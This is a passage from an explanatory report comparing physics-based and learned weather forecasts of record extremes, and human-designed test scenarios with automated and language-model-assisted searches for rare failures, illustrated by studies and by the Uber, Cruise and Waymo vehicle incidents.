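The experiment compared only versions of a single network, so it could not show that a physics-based model would have forecast the storms better. FourCastNet is also an early model. Sun and colleagues did not test newer ones, but they expect them to have the same difficulty because they learn in a similar way.

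### Physics and learned forecasts on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading learned models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They collected cases in which the temperature or wind at a place broke the local record for that month set between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could produce many records at neighbouring places.

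The learned models were usually more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. The learned models underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, as if something limited how extreme their forecasts could be. They also tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data, so agreement among several of them would be only weak evidence that a forecast was right.

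*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes a similar pattern for cyclone paths. Pangu-Weather, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, predicted paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of forecast. Suppose a town has an equal chance of reaching 34°C or 42°C tomorrow, and its record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error should predict the average, 38°C. It will then miss every record, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it could predict 42°C. If researchers look only at days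 when the record was broken, HRES will seem better even if its forecasts contain no more information.

Zhang and colleagues partly allowed for this by also selecting cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, regardless of the actual weather, and HRES still did better. But a fairer comparison would use ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of likely outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two newer learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not).

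| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. Wessel and colleagues based these figures on ECMWF's own estimates of the weather, which both learned models had used in training. The learned models' advantage was less consistent when they used ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble then had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Only about half of the records in ERA5, and 40% of those in ECMWF's estimates, appeared in both datasets.

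In a more independent check against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 still improved the three-day Brier score for record heat by 10% and WeatherGen by 7%. About half of the stations' heat records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. This is good evidence that physics-based forecasts no longer have a general advantage on record heat, though it covers only one year and one kind of weather.

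The evidence on cyclones is more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to a storm's actual position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But both learned models they tested on that year's storms underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The paper also cites the TCBench benchmark, in which a different physics-based ensemble predicted storm paths better than the learned ones.

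The newer models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.88 in the reference data. This test is less demanding than Sun and colleagues' check of the balance of forces, because a model can rank storms correctly and still make all of them too weak.

### Unprecedented in one place or everywhere

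These results conflict less than they seem to, because a local record may not be new to a model trained on global data. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would have been ordinary in Baghdad. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast, another model they tested, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred elsewhere. The transfer between oceans that Sun and colleagues found also fits this explanation.

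Their main experiment removed strong cyclones in every region from the training data, which is a much harder test. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits on how far learned models can extrapolate. Neither the heat comparison nor the 2025 cyclone comparison involved retraining the newer models without a class of events, so it is unclear whether those models would pass the test that FourCastNet failed.

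Knowledge of physics could also supply the missing examples. Sun and colleagues suggest using a physics-based model to generate strong cyclones and adding them to the training data, but warn that fitting these artificial storms into realistic global weather may be difficult. Zhang's institute in Karlsruhe also recommends training on simulated extremes (KIT, 2026).

Researchers can also search for storms that have never been observed. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that can calculate how each small change in the initial conditions affects the storm, and repeatedly adjusted those conditions to steer it towards the east coast of the United States. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. They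 produced similar storms from four other hurricanes. The search found a hazard with no example in the record, but people chose which hazard to look for by aiming for a storm like Sandy.

### How far the comparison applies to designers

Weather models encode laws of motion and heat that physicists have tested for generations, and forecasters compare the models' output with new weather every day. A robot company may have no comparably tested model of how wet glass, a new sensor and a distracted operator affect one another. If its engineers misunderstand the sensor, they could confidently reach the wrong conclusions. Engineers can also be wrong when they do understand the mechanism, as the geotechnical engineers were when they misjudged the embankment's height.

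Forecasts based on well-tested physical laws still contain errors that past data can correct. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble underpredicted record heat. Wessel and colleagues fitted a simple formula to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the share of records hotter than every forecast fell from about 40% to between 9% and 16%. The corrected forecasts predicted records too often, but they show that physical models and past data can each make up for errors in the other.

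A physics-based model also calculates the consequences of its equations at every point on a grid, so a storm can appear in the results without anyone having imagined it. Designers who know the physics still have to notice the important combinations themselves. The designers of the Browns Ferry plant presumably knew that fire destroys cables, but they still left the safety systems' cables together. The closest equivalent to a weather model is therefore a simulator built from known mechanisms, and even that leaves out whatever its builders assumed could not fail.

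Forecasting also differs from anticipating the causes of failures. A forecast starts from measurements of today's atmosphere and predicts what will happen next. Meteorologists already know that hurricanes exist and roughly how they form. The equivalent for the robot would be a warning, as it approaches a wet shelter, that it is about to hit the glass. To write a test scenario months earlier, someone has to suspect that shelters are a problem before any measurements indicate it.

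The amount of data also differs greatly. Recorded every six hours, the atmospheric data from 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 snapshots of the entire atmosphere. If a network trained on that much data could not extrapolate to stronger cyclones, there is little reason to trust a predictor trained on 5,000 delivery trips and 20 rescues to anticipate a new kind of failure.

The robot company could copy Sun and colleagues' method on a small scale. It could remove every rescue with one known cause, such as wet leaves, retrain its predictor and check whether the predictor still rates those trips as dangerous. It could then repeat this for each other cause. With so few rescues the results would be rough, and passing would not show that the predictor could recognise a cause unlike any in the record. But repeated failure would be a clear warning not to rely on the predictor for unseen causes.

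## People and automated search compared directly, and combined

To find out whether its engineers would have done better than its predictor, the robot company would have to give people and an automated search the same task. Retraining the predictor with known causes removed would not make that comparison. Which did better could depend on how the company scored the results.

### What a fair contest needs

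Suppose the company gives its engineers two weeks to write test scenarios, and runs a guided search on the same simulator for the same two weeks. The engineers' scenarios produce 12 failures and the search produces 90. Staff watch the recordings and trace the engineers' failures to six causes and the search's to three. The search found fewer causes because it kept trying variations on situations that had already failed.

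Staff also estimate the harm each cause would do in a million trips. Each of the engineers' six causes would spoil about 50 meals, as would each of two causes the search found. The search's third cause is wet glass, which the robots would hit about 100 times. The company counts a broken pane as 100 times as bad as a spoiled meal.

| Way of scoring | Engineers | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Failures produced | 12 | 90 |
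| Distinct causes found | 6 | 3 |
| Expected harm from those causes, in spoiled meals | 300 | 10,100 |

The search scores higher on raw failures and harm, while the engineers score higher on causes. The last row is the expected number of failures from each cause times the harm each failure does, summed over all causes. This measure best suits a question about rare, severe causes, but it is also the hardest to fill in because it needs a real-world failure rate for each cause.

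Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, draw a similar distinction for software by measuring the share of faults found and the fall in the failure rate separately. Random testing has an advantage on the second measure, because a fault that causes more failures in use is also more likely to show up in a random test. Neither measure includes severity, which the robot company would have to add.

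Two weeks of engineers' work and two weeks of automated search may cost different amounts, because the engineers need salaries while the search needs computing time and someone to build a simulator. Uesato and colleagues' predictor also needed a long training log, which their comparison with random testing did not count. Littlewood and colleagues suggest measuring effort in units, such as a number of test cases or an analyst's hours, chosen so that a manager would be equally happy with one unit of either method.

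The engineers and the automated search also need the same definition of failure, set before they start. A search counts anything its scoring rule marks as a failure, which might include every time the robot brushes against a hedge. The comparison would then be unfair to engineers who didn't test for hedge contact because they thought it trivial.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) ran an early contest between people and a sampling procedure. They paid people to find web pages that a hate-speech classifier had labelled wrongly. The classifier was meant to help companies keep their adverts away from hate speech, and it gave a confidence score with each label.

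Checking pages at random finds serious mistakes very slowly. Less than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier labels 95% of pages correctly, staff have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it flagged. Testers therefore often concentrate on pages with low confidence scores, where mistakes are more common. But this makes them less likely to find mistakes made with high confidence, which Attenberg and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". A guided search that relies on a system's own uncertainty has the same weakness.

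The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that trusted human judges found the classifier had misclassified.

The rules needed several revisions. At first, workers waited minutes to hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers started showing the classifier's label immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged. These mistakes were easier to find and less serious. Some workers cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the label was wrong. In the final version, the researchers set a separate task for each kind of mistake and paid more for mistakes with higher confidence scores.

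They compared the workers' submissions with a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the sampled pages and 27% of the submitted ones. A second classifier, which detected adult content, was wrong on 16% of the sample and more than 25% of the submissions.

A quarter of the mistakes workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the mistakes in the sample were borderline cases.

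Attenberg and colleagues checked whether the workers had simply collected oddities. They trained a new model on the workers' finds to distinguish pages wrongly passed as harmless from pages wrongly flagged. It did well on finds it had not trained on, which suggests that the classifier's mistakes followed patterns. But it did badly on the mistakes from the random sample, and a model trained on that sample did badly on the workers' finds, so the two methods seem to have exposed different weaknesses.

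The difference between 27% and 9% probably overstates the workers' advantage. They saw the classifier's label before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could look at many pages and discard those with correct labels. The random sample wasn't filtered this way. The rates are also per page rather than per hour or per dollar, so they don't show which method took less time or money.

The difference in the kind of mistakes found is more convincing. Workers had a financial reason to look for confident mistakes, but the sample also included plenty of pages with high confidence scores, and few of those turned out to be mistakes. The sample was still a fairly weak comparison, because it was drawn by a fixed rule that did not adjust as mistakes were found. The experiment showed that ordinary people can find confident mistakes that this kind of sampling misses, but not that they would do better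 than a guided search. In an article on a later version of the research, the NYU Center for Data Science calls people much more competent than machine-learning systems at judging where a data set has holes, which is a stronger claim than the 2011 comparison supports.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes dividing the work between a program and people. The program learns simple rules that approximate how the classifier reaches its confident labels, and people try to find exceptions to those rules. For the delivery robot, one such rule might be "if the depth sensor detects nothing, the way is clear". An engineer who read this rule would probably think of glass much sooner than one who hadn't.

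### A language model that suggests tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave a language model much of the work of writing tests. Their tool, AdaTest, pairs a person with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to test another model. Each round has four steps:

1. The tool gives GPT-3 about seven existing tests on a topic, and GPT-3 generates between 25 and 150 more.
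2. The tool runs the new tests on the target model and sorts them by how close they come to failure, or how badly they fail.
3. The person reads the top few, discards any that are invalid and keeps the good ones.
4. The tool uses the tests that the person kept to prompt GPT-3 in the next round.

In this guided search, GPT-3 proposes the situations and a person decides what counts as a failure. One tester wanted to find complaints that a sentiment classifier would label as positive, and reached a clear failure by way of near-failures. The classifier gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive, a suggested sentence about pizza a 28% chance, one about escargot 60%, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 94%.

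Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to test a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model. For each task, participants had eight minutes and started with four tests that the model passed. They used either AdaTest or CheckList, a tool for writing tests and templates by hand. With AdaTest they found about five times as many failures per minute, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

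Designers had already written CheckList tests for the same classifier on the same topics. The classifier had an error rate of 4% on one test, which included plainly positive sentences, and made no errors on another, which used negated positive sentences. Yet participants found many failures. For example, the classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. A designer who had tested the first sentence would have had little reason to try the second.

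Another 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political statements that a filter would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when writing their own. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

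Half of these testers were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. When other people checked the statements, those testers wrote for their own side passed about twice as often as those they wrote for the other side. GPT-3's suggestions evidently did not replace knowledge of the people the filter would affect.

AdaTest also found gaps in one company's existing tests. A team there was building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already used CheckList to find the model's failures and GPT-3 to generate data for fixing them. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many failures they hadn't known about. Some involved kinds of sentence nobody had thought to test, such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". Others were failures the team believed it had fixed.

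Repairs often caused new failures. When Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a classifier to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began to label negative ones as neutral. A second round of testing exposed this. The calculations comparing driving more miles with choosing scenarios assumed perfect repairs, so they are too optimistic for systems like these.

People took part on both sides of all these comparisons, so they measure how much a language model helps a human tester, not how well either does alone. Ribeiro and Lundberg also didn't weight failures by severity or by how often real users would encounter them. A mislabelled restaurant review does little harm, and it is unclear how many of the failures were rare.

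AdaTest had a person check the tests GPT-3 suggested because many were invalid. GPT-3 is several generations old, and a stronger model would probably need less correction, but a person would still have to decide how the system being tested should behave.

### When little data about the system is not little data

The tasks in the AdaTest experiment started with no examples of failure, but GPT-3 could still suggest useful tests because it had learned from an enormous amount of text, which no doubt included many ways of praising and criticising a restaurant.

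"Limited historical data" accurately describes what the robot company knows about its robots and what a predictor trained only on the company's log has learned from, but it describes a general language model poorly. Such a model is closer to Meehl's observer, who knew about broken legs, than to his formula. If asked to list hazards for a pavement robot, it could draw on text about depth sensors, clean glass, level crossings and failed circuit boards. It might suggest a stall on a railway line even though nothing in the 5,000 trips pointed to one.

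The defenders' premise that a model cannot represent what is absent from its data is much weaker when the data include a large share of what people have written. Published text still will not describe causes of failure specific to the company, such as a fault in its latest sensor or a habit its remote operators have picked up, but an engineer who works there might know about both.

Broad training also makes comparisons harder to judge. A language model whose training data include news from after March 2026 may have been trained on reports of the Chicago bus shelter crashes. If it then lists glass shelters as a hazard, it may be reproducing those reports rather than anticipating the crashes. A fair test would need a model whose training data ended before the incidents used to score it.

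A language model may overlook the same causes that engineers do, because it learned about hazards largely from what engineers and other people wrote. That would reduce the benefit of using both.

### Why a second method can be worth more than a second round

Littlewood and colleagues worked out how that benefit depends on what each method misses. For a method A, let θ_A(i) be the probability that one round of A misses cause i. A round could be two weeks of scenario writing or one run of a guided search. Writing E for the average over all causes, weighted by how common each is, the shares of causes missed are:

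- one round of A: E(θ_A)
- two rounds of A: E(θ_A²) = E(θ_A)² + Var(θ_A)
- one round of A and one of B: E(θ_A·θ_B) = E(θ_A)·E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Var is the variance, which measures how much the chance of a miss differs between causes. It is positive unless every cause is equally hard to find. When it is positive, a second round of the same method does worse than it would if its misses were independent of the first round's, because the causes left after one round are mostly those the method is bad at finding. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when both methods tend to miss the same causes and negative when each tends to find what the other misses.

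Suppose half the causes of the robot's failures involve people, such as an operator who misreads a camera image, and half involve unusual combinations of speed, distance and surface. Engineers miss a cause of the first kind with probability 0.2 and one of the second with probability 0.9. For the guided search, the probabilities are 0.9 for the first kind and 0.2 for the second.

| What the company runs | Causes involving people: missed | Unusual combinations: missed | Average missed |
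|---|---|---|---|
| One round of engineers | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Two rounds of engineers | 4% | 81% | 42.5% |
| Two rounds of guided search | 81% | 4% | 42.5% |
| One round of each | 18% | 18% | 18% |

If each of two rounds missed 55% of causes independently of the other, the company would miss about 30% (0.55²) after both. It misses about 12 percentage points more than that if it repeats a method, and about 12 points less if it uses both methods.

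The gain disappears if the search tends to miss the same kinds of causes as the engineers. Suppose it also misses 20% of the causes involving people and 90% of the unusual combinations. One round of each then misses (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9)/2, or 42.5%, of all causes, the same as two rounds of engineers. The search alone still misses 55%, as before, but it no longer makes up for the engineers' weakness on unusual combinations.

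Partial overlap is probably more realistic. We can model this by adding to the original figures a third class of causes, as common as each of the others, that neither method ever finds. An example might be the simultaneous failure of sensors that everyone expects to back one another up. One round of each method then misses (0.18 + 0.18 + 1)/3, or 45%, of the causes. Almost three quarters of the missed causes belong to the third class, and further rounds of either method would increase that proportion.

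A short argument shows when mixing is the better choice. The square of θ_A − θ_B can't be negative, and it follows that

E(θ_A·θ_B) ≤ ½ · [E(θ_A²) + E(θ_B²)].

One round of each method therefore misses no more than the average of what the two methods miss when repeated. If they do equally well when repeated, mixing them beats repeating either, unless both methods are equally likely to miss each cause. But if one method is much better, repeating it may be the best choice.

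### Planted faults in railway software

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Researchers had trained computer science students either to check the code by reading it or to test the program by running it, and the analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. The researchers had planted eight faults in each of the two programs, chosen from faults they had seen at signalling contractors. Because they knew which faults were present, they could measure what both groups missed, which isn't possible in an open-ended search for unknown failures.

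| Program | Checking twice misses | Testing twice misses | One of each misses | One of each, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

Combining the two methods worked best for both programs, but the advantage was larger for the second, where their strengths were more complementary. In that program, 94% of testers missed a fault that only 15% of checkers missed, while 81% of checkers missed another that only 28% of testers missed. The fault most likely to escape both methods was not especially hard for either group to find, as about 59% of checkers and 50% of testers missed it.

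Combining checking and testing would not be best for every program. Among checkers, 70% missed faults in the labels for a train's route along the track, compared with 29% of testers. For all other faults, the figures were 33% and 55%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that in a program with equal numbers of these two types, testing twice would miss 19.2% of faults, while one round each of checking and testing would miss 19.4%. The right mixture therefore depends on which types of fault are present, which is hard to know in advance for rare causes.

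People carried out both methods, so these percentages don't apply to a comparison between engineers and a learned model. The formulas do, and the robot company could estimate their terms. It could ask several engineers who had never seen its log to list possible causes, then count how many engineers missed each known cause. It could also retrain its predictor with each known cause left out of the training data in turn, to see which ones the predictor misses. The results would give an early indication of whether the engineers and the predictor miss the same causes, though only for causes the company already knows about.

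The model also assumes that the two methods find or miss any given cause independently. This assumption is doubtful if the same engineers write the scenarios and build the simulator for the search, because an engineer who forgets that the electronics can fail will leave that failure out of both.

### People mark the danger and a search looks for more

People and learned models can also work together in the same search. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway with 40 other vehicles. A search program tried to cause a collision by choosing when each of the eight nearest vehicles would brake, accelerate, change lanes or carry on.

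People first looked at moments from earlier runs and marked each as dangerous or safe. A neural network learned from these labels to estimate the probability, μ, that a new moment was dangerous, along with the uncertainty of its estimate, σ². At each step before a collision, the search received a reward of

(1 − σ²)·β·μ + σ²·h,

where h depends on the distance between the car and the vehicle ahead, and β puts the two terms on a similar scale. When the network is confident, the learned human judgement dominates. When it is uncertain, the search relies more on distance.

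Du and Driggs-Campbell compared the search using human labels with the same search using distance alone. For the runs that ended in failure, they measured how much of each run broke a published set of rules for safe driving. In one of two starting arrangements, the median rose from 21% with distance alone to 32% with the human labels. The proportion also rose in the other.

They also tried a reward based on the car's own estimates of how much its choice of action mattered, but this helped only slightly. When a crash is unavoidable, every action has a similarly bad expected result, so this measure rates the moment as unimportant even though anyone watching would see the danger. As with the hate-speech classifier, the system's own scores were a poor guide to its worst failures.

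The measurements don't establish that the human labels revealed more causes, because they covered only runs that had already ended in failure. A search could score very well by finding longer and more reckless versions of one type of crash. The comparison was between different rewards for an automated search and included no human-designed scenarios. The paper's title refers to domain experts, but the paper doesn't identify the people who did the labelling.

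Still, the division of work makes sense because recognising danger in a recording is easier than imagining it beforehand. Labelling should therefore suffer less from the availability problem that affected the fault trees. An engineer who would never have listed a certain lane change can mark it as dangerous once the search has produced it, but cannot label anything that does not appear in the simulator.

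### Incident reports that extend a list

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a different combination, used at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. A team there used FMEA to list 23 failure modes in its standard radiotherapy. Software then displayed these as buttons on screens around the department. Staff who noticed an incident could press the matching button or, if none matched, report a new issue.

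If a new issue could have led to unintended radiation, a physicist traced the event back to the steps that might have contributed. A team from several professions reviewed each proposed addition before it went on the list and appeared as a new button.

Staff submitted 304 reports in about 15 months, 133 of them relevant to the list. The original entries covered 91 of these (68%), close to the coverage in the two British hospital studies. The other 42 reports led to 16 new entries. The original list covered five of the six incidents that had an adverse effect, but only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses.

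Seven of the new entries were serious enough to score 8 for severity, based on the worst that could happen. In one, a clerk who mistypes a returning patient's details creates a second record, so doctors may not notice the patient's earlier radiation. Staff reported this seven times. In another, an experimental deep-learning program mistakes healthy tissue, or a bleed, for a tumour and marks it for treatment.

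The earlier radiotherapy studies found that failures missing from the original list mattered less than those on it. Kornek and colleagues found no significant difference in risk priority numbers between the original entries and the ones they added. They suggest this may be because, when sorting the reports, they did not add entries for incidents with negligible effects.

The reports were much less useful for estimating how often failures occur. Only one of the 23 original entries received enough reports to justify a higher rating. It concerned missing or wrong outlines of organs that radiation should avoid, and 68 reports raised its expected frequency from several times a year to once a month. Twelve entries received no reports. Kornek and colleagues suspected some underreporting because their rate during treatment was about half that recorded at two other cancer centres.

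The study compared the list with reports from a single department and had no control department without the system. It also used no learned model to analyse the reports, so it shows how a growing record can extend a human list, but not what such a model would add. Staff had to notice each incident, and people had to work out its causes.

A system like this can add a cause only after something has gone wrong. It is most useful when a severe cause produces near misses before it harms anyone. At least some of the 14 near misses that the original list didn't cover may have been early signs of such a cause. For the robot company, late braking at a shop door would be a near miss of this kind, but a robot might stall on the railway line without warning.

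## Accidents and incidents that existing tests missed

Investigators can use an accident to check how well the people responsible had prepared for it. Three questions bear on the choice between human-designed scenarios and learned models:

- Had the designers named the cause?
- Did the data available beforehand contain anything like it?
- Would a guided search have included the situation in its range?

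Designers may have identified the cause of a failure but judged it too unlikely to test, tested it badly, or left it unfixed. More imagination or a better model can help with causes that nobody has identified, but not when a company already knows about a cause and does nothing to remove it.

### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified the woman in the last six seconds before the crash.

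| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
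| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated one woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history of movement. The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only by extrapolating from the person's speed while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

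When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software was also designed not to brake hard if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour just before it hit the woman.

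Uber had identified the broad cause, which was pedestrians crossing the road away from crosswalks. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which crossed this way. Operators told investigators that they also met such pedestrians on public roads while the cars were driving themselves, "routinely" in one passage of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" in another. The board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed an anticipated risk. It is less clear whether anyone had identified the narrower chain of events, in which the software keeps reclassifying a person pushing a bicycle and so loses her tracking history.

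Uber relied on its operators to make up for the software's limitations, although it had evidence that they could be inattentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 of them breaking its rules on phone use. In autumn 2017, it also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

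The amount of available data depended on what counted as a failure. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. From September 2016 until the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a passer-by vandalised it. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. A predictor fitted to these 37 events would have learned mainly to predict when the test car would be hit from behind.

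The encounters with pedestrians could have been much more informative. Each time the software mispredicted a pedestrian's path, it produced an example of the weakness, even if the person was nowhere near the car. Like Rabiee and colleagues, Uber could have trained a predictor on such errors, which it would have had to find in its recordings, without needing a collision.

After the crash, Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded. Uber's design switched that system off during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

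Varying her path was easy once someone had specified a pedestrian crossing at that point, but a guided search before the crash would have needed the same specification. If its designers had let pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, as the software assumed they would, the search could not have produced the crash. Volvo's simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a search that made the same assumption, Uber's software might have classified the woman correctly throughout, which would have hidden the failure.

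Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

### What happened after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

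The car had detected and tracked the woman correctly before the other driver hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors that Exponent, an engineering consultancy, identified. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had its own position wrong. As a result, it continued driving instead of making an emergency stop.

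Designers had evidently considered collisions, because the car could make an emergency stop after one. The three errors do not show whether the designers had also considered a person trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), who examined the accident, describes two documents from the external investigation that Cruise commissioned: a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, much of which concerns who knew what and who told whom, and a redacted version of Exponent's 86-page technical analysis. The redactions limit how far outsiders can check the design decisions, so it would be unwise to conclude that the designers had not identified the cause beforehand.

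The company's first account to regulators would have been even less useful. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. A database built from such early accounts could have recorded a collision started by another driver but omitted the dragging, which Cruise's own software caused.

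Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about Cruise cars almost from the start of service in summer 2022, with problems including stranded cars, erratic driving and interference with emergency vehicles. None of these resembles the accident in which a Cruise car dragged a person, but Cruise's own logs may have contained relevant data that the public complaints didn't reveal.

A guided search would have needed to include another driver who could knock a pedestrian into the car's path, and to continue after the impact. A search designed only to cause a collision, like Du and Driggs-Campbell's, could record the first impact as a success and end there, without revealing that the car would drive away with someone underneath.

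Testers could avoid this by defining a second failure, such as "the car moves while touching a person". The delivery company could do the same. If its simulator stops as soon as a robot touches glass, the company won't find out whether the robot keeps pushing.

### A software update and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report.

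According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to two parts of its software that worked badly together. One was an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The other was a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, which Waymo introduced in a release dated 20 August and deployed broadly in mid-September. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and would then move off to clear the path.

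Waymo's designers had clearly identified the hazard, since the cars were meant to stop for school buses. The recall report does not state whether anyone had considered how the new prediction method might affect the older feature, or which tests the August release had passed. Waymo may not have identified the interaction as a possible cause, or it may have known about the possibility and tested it badly.

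Miles driven on older software were an unreliable guide to this cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Based on this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. But Waymo later reported that the behaviour had appeared only with the August release. If that is right, the first 100 million miles could not have included an example of it.

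The failure was not very rare once the release was in use. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The rate per encounter with a stopped school bus must have been far higher, because most miles do not include one.

A guided search could probably have found this failure if it had run on the August release and included stopped school buses. It could have checked the simple rule that the car must not move off while the bus's stop arm is out. Each run would have had to last long enough for the car to stop, wait and start again, because a test that ended with the car safely stopped would have counted as a pass.

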